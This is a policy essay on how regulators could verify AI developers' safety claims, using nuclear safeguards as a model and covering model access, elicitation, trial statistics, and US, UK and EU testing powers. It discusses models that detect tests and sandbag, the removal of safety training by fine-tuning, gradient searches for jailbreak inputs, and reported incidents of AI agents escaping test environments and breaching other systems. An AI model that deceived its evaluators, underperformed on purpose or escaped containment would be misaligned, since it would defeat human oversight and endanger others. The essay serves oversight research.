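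A declaration is **correct** if everything in it is true, and **complete** if it leaves out nothing that it should contain. If a country declares 10 tonnes of uranium at one site and inspectors find exactly 10 tonnes there, that part of the declaration is correct, but the declaration is incomplete if the country has another plant that it left out. Weighing the uranium at the first site would not reveal the hidden plant unless that plant used material from the declared stock. The IAEA defines its safeguards as independent verification of both correctness and completeness, but for decades it concentrated on correctness.

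### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material where it should have been. After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons work and admit inspectors. The IAEA quickly assembled a 35-member team, which met in Vienna for its briefing on 13 May 1991.

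Over the following months, inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to stop a convoy of trucks. The inspectors photographed the trucks anyway, and the pictures showed enrichment equipment.

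The agency's governing board concluded that the agency already had the right and the duty to check whether declarations were complete. But inspectors lacked information about where to look and a routine way to get access. The access problem soon arose again in North Korea. Laboratory analysis in 1992 suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites, and North Korea refused.

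In May 1997 the IAEA board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for a further agreement that countries can choose to accept. Governments that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of sensitive equipment, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth and have a laboratory look for microscopic particles, which enrichment tends to leave even after careful cleaning. A government may cover commercially sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still answer the question that brought them there.

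The agency words its findings according to the access it had. The Acronym Institute records that in 2006 the agency monitored 78 countries that had full safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. It concluded only that *declared* material in these countries had remained in peaceful use. It drew the same conclusion about Iran, but could not resolve its questions about whether Iran's declarations were complete.

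### What an AI administrator could borrow

An AI administrator could also report separately on correctness and completeness. For example, she might publish one finding that a developer's 12 reported test results match its logs, and another on how widely she searched for unreported incidents. A single "verified" label would suggest that she had checked for omissions even if she had only compared numbers.

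The broader declarations under the Additional Protocol are also worth copying. A law could make developers list every large training run, every dangerous-capability test they started and every model that staff use internally. Most entries would be harmless, but the more a developer has to declare, the harder it is to keep a false account consistent. An inspector who found a cancelled biology test could check whether it was on the list, and leaving it off would itself be a violation.

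Resident inspectors would also help if they understood what they saw. Suppose a developer's monitoring system produces so many alerts that engineers raise the alarm threshold every week. A resident inspector might see this as routine maintenance, as the Davis-Besse inspectors apparently saw the clogged filters. She would need technical training and a central team to compare her notes with reports from other developers. The seven-year limit on postings seems long for an industry where staff and models change so quickly.

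Independent measurement is the most valuable practice to copy. IAEA inspectors bring their own instruments and send samples to laboratories the agency has approved. The AI equivalent is a test that the administrator designs and runs herself, on a model she can confirm is the one customers will use.

### Where the comparison breaks down

People have proposed nuclear-style inspection for AI for several years. OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the most powerful AI projects might eventually need something like the IAEA. The next month, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British policy institute, argued that the nuclear model would not work for AI.

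*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes more hopefully that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty need not be harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. But this depends on checking large stocks of specialized chips, and on new methods for determining what the chips have done without exposing secrets. The paper therefore offers stronger support for checking how much computing a developer used than for checking what its models can do.

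The main difference from AI is that nuclear material is conserved. If a kilogram of plutonium leaves a store, the stock falls by a kilogram, and the missing material must be somewhere else. A model's capability can't be tracked this way. Two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in capability, and a better prompt can quickly raise a model's test score.

Computing use is the closest equivalent. Suppose a developer claims to have trained a model with fewer than 10^26 operations, on a cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The cluster could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days and would need about 290 days to reach the threshold, so an inspector who confirms the chip count, speed and dates can accept the claim for that cluster. She would still have to check whether the developer used other clusters, and she could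 not determine from the operation count whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

Software is also easy to copy, and copying a model's weights leaves the original untouched, whereas stealing plutonium leaves less of it behind. An unbroken seal on a server can show that nobody has opened the case, but not that nobody copied the weights over the network or that no copy existed before the inspector sealed it.

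Finally, the NRC can suspend or revoke a nuclear operator's licence, and the Atomic Energy Act makes a material false statement in an application grounds for revocation. The three state AI laws contain no comparable sanction, though the MONITOR Act, a federal bill, would introduce licensing.

A regulator with the power to shut down a plant may hesitate to use it. The NRC's Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that the NRC's decision to let Davis-Besse run past the inspection deadline was largely driven by a desire to limit FirstEnergy's financial losses. An administrator who could take a popular AI model off the market would face similar pressure, probably from customers as well as the developer.

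## Access to the model before release

Nuclear inspectors weigh and sample the material themselves. To check an AI model in the same way, an official has to run it, which requires **model access**. The most limited kind is an account on the public chatbot, and the most extensive lets the official examine and alter the numbers inside the model. No state or federal AI law entitles an official to test an unreleased model, so government testers get only the access that developers agree to give them.

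### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for deep access. At the time, outside testers of the leading models could do little more than send prompts and read the answers, which the paper calls **black-box** access. **White-box** access lets a tester see and change everything inside the model, and **grey-box** access is limited to part of it. **Outside-the-box** access gives the tester records of how the developer built and tested the model.

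These labels are too loose to put in a statute. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, apply "black-box" to a tester who can only send prompts, and also to one who can switch off the safeguards and read the model's reasoning. The two papers also disagree about fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put its ordinary form under grey-box. A law that promised "grey-box access" would therefore invite a dispute about whether testers could fine-tune. It would be safer to list what the tester gets:

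| What the tester gets | What she can check | What can still mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts through the public interface | How the product treats an ordinary customer | Safeguards hide what the model could do without them |
| The model with safeguards switched off | What a user could do after getting past the safeguards | Poor prompting, or a model that holds back |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether a low score comes from refusal, confusion or inability | The text may not match how the model reached its answer |
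| Permission to fine-tune | Abilities that safety training has suppressed | Badly chosen training examples, or too little time |
| Internal parameters | Hidden behaviour that ordinary prompts have not triggered | The methods are still immature |
| Training and evaluation records | Whether the developer's own tests were sound | Missing or false records |

Developers use two kinds of safeguards. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous prompts and answers. A tester who wants to know what the model can do should ask for a version without the refusal training, known as a "helpful-only" model, and have the classifiers turned off. The developer may admit that the model is dangerous but claim that the safeguards contain it, so the tester also needs the normal version to test that claim.

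Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps can show a tester that the model withheld an answer it could have given, or that it misread the question. But they are not a reliable record. Casper and colleagues point out that language models' explanations of their decisions often don't reflect how the models reached those decisions.

Fine-tuning access matters because safety training can be easy to remove. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety measures. A tester who can fine-tune the model can find out what it would do for someone who stole the weights and spent a little money on further training.

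A tester with access to the model's internal parameters can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. She can use them to search for inputs that make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, rather than guess which prompts might work. Some of these inputs look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. The tester can also study activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt.

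Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A tester who can only prompt the model has to collect examples and look for a pattern. If she can also see the model's activations, she can train a simple program to predict from them whether the user said he was conservative or liberal. If no such program succeeds, the model probably isn't using that information, and this failure is stronger evidence than any number of answers that show no flattery. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

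Testers need training and evaluation records, some of which a subpoena can also obtain, so that they don't have to repeat the developer's work. Fine-tuning a large model takes carefully chosen settings, which the developer may have spent weeks or months working out. Testers who have the developer's code and notes can start from those settings. They can also see which dangers the developer has already tested for and spend their time on others. In practice, outsiders may learn much less about the developer's own tests. For one evaluation, OpenAI gave the research group METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Charnock and colleagues cite this as an example of minimal disclosure.

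The developer can provide all of this access without handing over a copy of the model, because testers can send their instructions to its servers or work in a secure room at its offices. Some of what testers can see this way is still sensitive. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who sees the probability of each word in an answer may be able to work out details of the model's size and design.

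### How strong is the case for deeper access?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* rests mainly on earlier research into smaller or openly available models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) starts instead from black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists its advantages. A tester can try new inputs instead of relying on old records, the method works whatever the model's internal design, and the answers are the ones users would get. The paper does not settle when a tester needs more access. The two papers are compatible, because the right access depends on the claim being checked. Prompts through the public interface are a good start for checking that "the chatbot refuses to write malware", but a poor way to check that "the model cannot write malware".

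Some newer evidence supports deeper access. Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Che and colleagues in which attacks on a model's internals exposed harmful behaviour that prompts had missed. Those experiments used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The leading closed models plausibly behave similarly, but few outsiders have been able to check, because developers mostly withhold the access that could settle the question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to the internals of frontier systems as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

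Charnock and colleagues also revise the original argument by asking for deep access only in some cases. They suggest black-box access and basic information for a minor update, and grey-box access with more detailed information for a large jump in capability. They would reserve full access for a model that is a step change, or for cases where the release decision depends on the results. An administrator could adopt a similar scheme, but she should choose the level of access herself. If the level depended on the developer's own report that a model was only a minor update, the developer could also get a lighter check by reporting falsely.

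### Elicitation

Even with extensive access, a tester still has to draw out the model's best performance, and this elicitation can completely change the result.

The invented model scored 41 percent on the Pathogen Laboratory Test, below the developer's threshold of 60 percent. If the test has 100 questions and the model refused 50 of them, it got 41 of the other 50 right, or 82 percent of the questions it answered. It might score lower than 82 percent if it answered all 100, since the refused questions could be harder.

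The tester gets the helpful-only version and runs the test again. The model scores 57 percent, still under the threshold. She then gives it a search tool and a program that lets it check its work before answering, and it scores 66 percent. Both the developer's 41 percent and her 66 percent are honest results, but only hers comes close to what a determined user could get. Another week of work might raise the score further. A capability test gives a lower limit on what the model can do, and nobody knows how much more it can do.

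Developers often don't give testers enough time for elicitation. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests, build the supporting software or repeat failed runs. A short test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a report that cites one should include how long it lasted.

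A developer that wants to publish a low score also has a conflict of interest, because it has little reason to elicit the model's capabilities well and can under-elicit them without falsifying anything. An administrator could require developers to report the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the hours of work behind every published score, and then compare their effort with her own.

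### Models that recognise a test

Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut emissions during them. An AI model may learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. Tests often look artificial. They may include a conveniently placed password or a fictional company with no customers. A model that has learned to recognize such cues may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call **sandbagging**.

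Models' awareness of being tested has already complicated at least one evaluation. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo was concerned that this awareness might partly explain the result. If so, the low rates are weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks the stakes are real.

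If a model can tell that it is being tested, this weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones. A model that writes working attack code in a test is able to write it, whether or not it recognised the test, but if it doesn't, the tester has to consider that it could have and held back. Alarming results are a little less reliable in tests of behaviour, because a model might treat an obvious test as a game and do things it wouldn't otherwise do.

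Testers can make the setting more realistic, for instance by copying real work tasks, and can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Finding no such remarks is only weak evidence that the model didn't detect the test, since a model can use information that it never writes down. Fine-tuning a model on correct answers helps against sandbagging because it may bring out an ability that the model was withholding. With access to the internals, testers can also look for signs that the model represents the situation as a test. None of these methods is reliable enough yet for an official to certify that a model didn't detect that it was being tested.

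Casper and colleagues warn that a developer with information about black-box tests can adjust the model's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying flaw. An administrator should therefore keep some questions secret and change them regularly.

### How many clean trials does a claim need?

Suppose the developer's report has a fifth sentence: "The model helps with fewer than 1 percent of requests to write malicious software." The tester sends such requests and the model refuses them all. How many refusals does she need to support the claim?

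If the true failure rate is *p*, each trial has a probability of 1 − *p* of passing. If the trials are independent, the probability that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, she wants 95 percent confidence, so she looks for the failure rate at which a completely clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 percent. To support "below 0.1 percent", she needs about 3,000 such trials. After 30, she can't rule out a failure rate of 10 percent.

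These are minimums, and a sensible tester plans for more trials. If one of the trials fails, she needs about 475 in total to support the 1 percent claim. A true claim can also fail the check. A model with a real failure rate of 0.5 percent satisfies the claim but has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure.

An inspector can run 300 short prompts in minutes, but many dangerous abilities only appear in long tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network. If each attempt takes eight hours and she can run 20 at once, 300 attempts take five days and 3,000 take 50 days.

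The harder problem is that trials on one model are rarely independent. Suppose her 300 trials consist of 30 different requests, each sent ten times. A model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so the repeats add little. A standard correction for repeated measurements is

effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of repeats for each request and *r* is the correlation between them. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, her 300 trials are worth about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 5.5 percent. If the repeats always agree, she effectively has 30 trials and a bound of about 10 percent.

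Writing 300 different requests helps, but the requests may still share a weakness. If the same three people wrote them all in English, the test will miss a failure that occurs only in Welsh. If the model recognises the style of the test, every result will be biased in the same direction, and running 3,000 trials instead of 300 will not correct the bias.

Finally, the rule of three assumes that the test requests are a random sample of what users will send. Testers can roughly achieve this for ordinary customers, but attackers search for a request that works and can then repeat and share it. For a model that helps with one malicious request in 1,000, it is more useful to know how long an attacker needs to find that one. More generally, Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Anyone reporting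 a failure rate should therefore say where the test requests came from.

### What the US testing centre gets

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. CAISI also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, all five major US frontier developers take part.

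The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) appears to have reasonably good access to models before release. NIST says that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies. NIST's notice doesn't mention fine-tuning, internal parameters or a minimum testing period.

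By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements also cover testing after release, so we can't tell from the total how many models CAISI tested in time to influence a launch.

The publication part of the arrangement has broken down. About a week after the executive order of 2 June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told it to take down the announcement of its May agreements. CAISI continued to test models internally. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking why since August.

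If CAISI's tests contradict a developer's published claim but the results stay secret, officials may know that the claim is false while investors, customers and state regulators continue to rely on it. There are good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as a working method for attacking a power grid, but the case for hiding an incorrect published score from the public seems much weaker.

CAISI is also weak as an institution. Tom's Hardware noted in May that it had no permanent legal standing. ABC News reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Officials recently asked the staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials said. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and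 Standards for Super Intelligence. Some critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that closer ties will bring more money, and both could happen.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides a second route to early access. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

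The 30 days therefore end when trusted partners get the model, and the public may get it later. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations. But the European figure is a minimum, while the American order sets only a maximum, so a developer that offers three days' access still meets the order's terms.

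The order is a poor tool for checking disclosures, mainly because it was written for a different purpose. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, using a classified process that assesses only "advanced cyber capabilities". The invented claim about biological weapons would therefore fall outside the order unless the model also had such capabilities. The order does not direct officials to compare their results with what the developer publishes. Access is also subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which protect the developer's secrets and could prevent officials from correcting a false statement.

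Outsiders can't tell how the framework works in practice. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the framework in August, but that the administration did not plan to publish it. The thresholds and the list of trusted partners were also secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It may well specify the model version, the depth of access and the publication rules, but only the participants would know.

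### The UK institute and the September refusals

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a larger budget than CAISI but a similar lack of legal power. It usually tests models before public release, on terms the developer accepts. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the arithmetic above, that is enough time for 300 eight-hour trials on 20 parallel systems if everything works the first time, but far too little for 3,000.

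AISI has been able to publish some of its work. In November 2024, it and CAISI's predecessor released a joint report on their pre-release testing of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report came out about four weeks after the model went on sale, so early customers had to decide whether to trust the model without seeing the results.

In September 2026 the institute lost access to some new models altogether. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a *Politico* report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The companies launched the models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. Neither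 company had responded to Kelly's questions by publication.

AISI could still buy access to the released models like any other customer, but their safeguards would hide what the models can do. A tester that depends on consent can lose its access without any court decision, vote or public explanation. In this case the pressure reportedly came from a foreign government, so even a developer that wanted to cooperate had a reason not to.

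### Does release now depend on government approval?

The June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Some lawyers doubted that this would hold in practice. Before the framework existed, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) warned that the review periods and other mechanisms "could harden into de facto compliance expectations".

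Later events give it some support. Ten days after the order, the government's export-control action led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public. Any developer that considers skipping the voluntary review now has to wonder whether something similar could happen to it. A senior US official's remark in September, which Kelly quotes from *Politico*, also sounds more like a rule than an invitation. Explaining why American testers should see models before British ones, the official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

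But that policy concerns which governments test a model first. Expecting developers to submit to review is also different from requiring them to pass it. None of these reports describes a developer that finished a review under the order, received a refusal and cancelled a launch because of it. In the September episode, the companies may even have released the models without waiting for the US review to finish. *Politico*'s report appeared two days after the launch and described the review as something that officials still wanted.

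Most likely, large developers feel strong pressure to offer early access and the government has shown it can stop a model by other means if it is alarmed enough. This falls short of a general approval system, but because the framework is secret, an informal veto could exist without outsiders knowing.

An approval system wouldn't necessarily verify a developer's disclosures either. Officials could clear a model for release because its hacking skills fell below a classified threshold, without ever looking at the developer's published safety report.

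### The four sentences again

Model access is most useful for checking sentence 3 of the invented report, the **capability claim** that "the model cannot materially help a novice make a biological weapon". Testers can refute the claim with one successful demonstration. If they fail to produce one, they have shown only that a team of their size, with their kind of access, did not manage it in the time they had. This is still much better evidence than the developer's word, particularly if the team could fine-tune the model and had a month.

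The tester can also check sentence 2, the **result claim** of 41 percent, by rerunning the same test on the same version with the same settings. Scores vary a little between runs, so 43 percent would be consistent with the report, but 64 percent would need explaining. She must be sure that she has the right version. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly during a 20-day test period, in which case the testers have examined a version that nobody will use. The developer should keep the tested version available after release so that the tester can compare it with the one on sale.

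Testers can learn almost nothing from running the model about sentence 1, the **process claim** that a safety review took place before release, because the model holds no record of the review. Promised safeguards are a partial exception. If a developer states in its framework that a classifier blocks requests about nerve agents, a tester can send some and check whether they are blocked.

Testing the model also mostly can't verify sentence 4, the **completeness claim** that no reportable incident occurred, because an incident is a past event. But test results can make the claim more or less believable. If a model breaks out of its test environment in a third of trials, and the developer has used it internally for months without reporting an escape, the administrator has reason to demand the logs from that internal use first.

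## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, lets the European Commission demand a developer's documents, test its model and fine the developer if it refuses either. No other law in force combines these powers. In the United States, officials can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 53 requires these companies to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers of such models must test them,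 assess and reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later.

### From a request to a fine

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance, without suspecting a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A developer's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

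Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the answers to an Article 91 request were insufficient to assess compliance, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. A serious alert could therefore lead to testing without a prior document request. In both cases the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, and may request access to the model through a programming interface (API) or other technical means, including source code.

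*Article 93* sets out what the Commission may then require:

- steps to comply with the documentation and copyright duties, or with the duty of foreign developers to appoint an EU representative;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

Only the risk-reduction measures depend on an evaluation. The Commission may order a withdrawal wherever it is "necessary and appropriate", a loose condition for the most drastic step. Before any of these demands, the AI Office may, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

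The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's substantive rules, ignoring a request for information, answering one misleadingly, refusing to take a measure it requests, or withholding access to the model. Negligence is enough, so a developer can be fined for a careless false answer as well as a deliberate one.

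Suppose the Commission doubts the hypothetical developer's score of 41 percent on the Pathogen Laboratory Test. It requests the logs of every run but receives only a summary. The Commission can fine the developer for an incomplete answer, or consult the Board and then demand access to the model. If its own testers get a score of 66 percent and conclude that the danger is serious, it can require stronger safeguards.

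Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But unlike a US agency, the Commission doesn't need a judge to enforce a request. A developer that asks the EU courts to annul a decision must normally comply with it while the case is pending.

The Act is less clear about a developer that would rather pay a fine than give access to its model. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which normally increase with each day of refusal, but it does not set a rate for them or specify when they apply.

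### The rules for testing a model

The Act leaves the practical details to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for far deeper access than "APIs" and "source code" suggest, including the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. It can demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning or a version of the model without safeguards, but employee-level access should normally include both. Developers must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed, which prevents a developer from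 providing a connection too slow to use.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which helps keep the test questions secret.

Outside experts must be independent of the developer. When judging independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership or staff, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but many of the most experienced evaluators work for developers under contract. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, and the Commission may find it hard to do without them. The developer can object to an expert in writing.

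The regulation gives developers further rights once a case is heading towards a fine. They have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. They receive redacted versions of the documents cited in the findings, and their outside lawyers and experts can normally read the full file under confidentiality terms. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request or other investigative step restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years in total, excluding time spent in court.

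In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds a prima facie breach. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such emergency procedure, so a developer would probably argue that the Commission had used a procedural regulation to give itself a new power.

None of these powers clearly lets the Commission test a model before release. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The American voluntary agreements may therefore allow earlier testing than the Commission's compulsory powers, as long as the developer cooperates.

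### No right to enter or question staff

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not let officials enter a developer's premises or compel its employees to answer questions. The Commission has both powers under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms. It can order an inspection of any platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. During an inspection, officials can enter the company's premises, copy records, seal rooms, demand explanations of algorithms and question staff. Outside an inspection, they can interview only people who consent.

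In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, adding similar powers over AI *systems* rather than models. A system is a product, such as a chatbot, that runs on a model. Under *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the AI Office can inspect the systems it supervises. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that these include systems whose developer also made the underlying model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, such as systems used in law enforcement.

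| | AI models | AI systems under the AI Office | Very large platforms and search engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act, Articles 91–93 | AI Act, Article 75a | Digital Services Act |
| Enter premises | No | Yes, within the EU | Yes |
| Question staff | No | Yes, during an inspection | Yes, during an inspection |
| Examine the technology | Yes, up to the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine for a misleading answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | 1% of turnover |

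ChatGPT is a system built on OpenAI's own models, so the AI Office could inspect OpenAI's Dublin office to check whether the chatbot follows the rules for systems. If officials found a document there about a model's risks, they could arguably use it under the rules for models too, because Article 75a lets them use what they find for any purpose of the Act. But they could not inspect the office for the stated purpose of checking a risk assessment under Article 55, and most of the relevant records and staff are in California, where the power of entry does not apply.

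On paper, the Commission is therefore best equipped to check **capability claims**, because it can test the model with the same access its developers have. It can also rerun the test behind a **result claim**. For **process claims** and **completeness claims**, it mostly has to rely on written answers. For example, it can't make a reviewer explain a backdated sign-off.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

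Article 55 is short and general, so the EU had independent experts write a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that describes how to comply. The Act lets a developer with a systemic-risk model rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. A developer that signs is still subject to requests and evaluations, but under Article 101 the Commission must take its commitments in the Code into account when setting a fine.

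The Code also turns vague duties in the Act into commitments that officials can check. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires testing but does not expressly require outside testers, whereas the Code does, with exceptions. A company that signed the Code would therefore struggle to argue that its own staff's tests were enough, an argument that other companies could still try. Similarly, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code gives them five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

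OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories of the Code, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

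### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The European Commission calls informal technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice", and uses its formal powers when these fall short. It did so within weeks, sending its first requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

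The Commission sent some requests to developers of the most advanced models, but Virkkunen did not name them. It asked how the companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but described the subject as safety, probably because it had merged the two sets of requests.

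Mätzler writes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company may lawfully ignore a simple request and must answer only if there is a formal decision. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction, and under it the developer "shall supply" the information. Mondaq therefore treats the requests as binding. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering, so an initial refusal would probably lead to a delay instead of a penalty.

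The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report. In Lisbon in November, Virkkunen said the companies had answered the first requests and the office had sent both more specific questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

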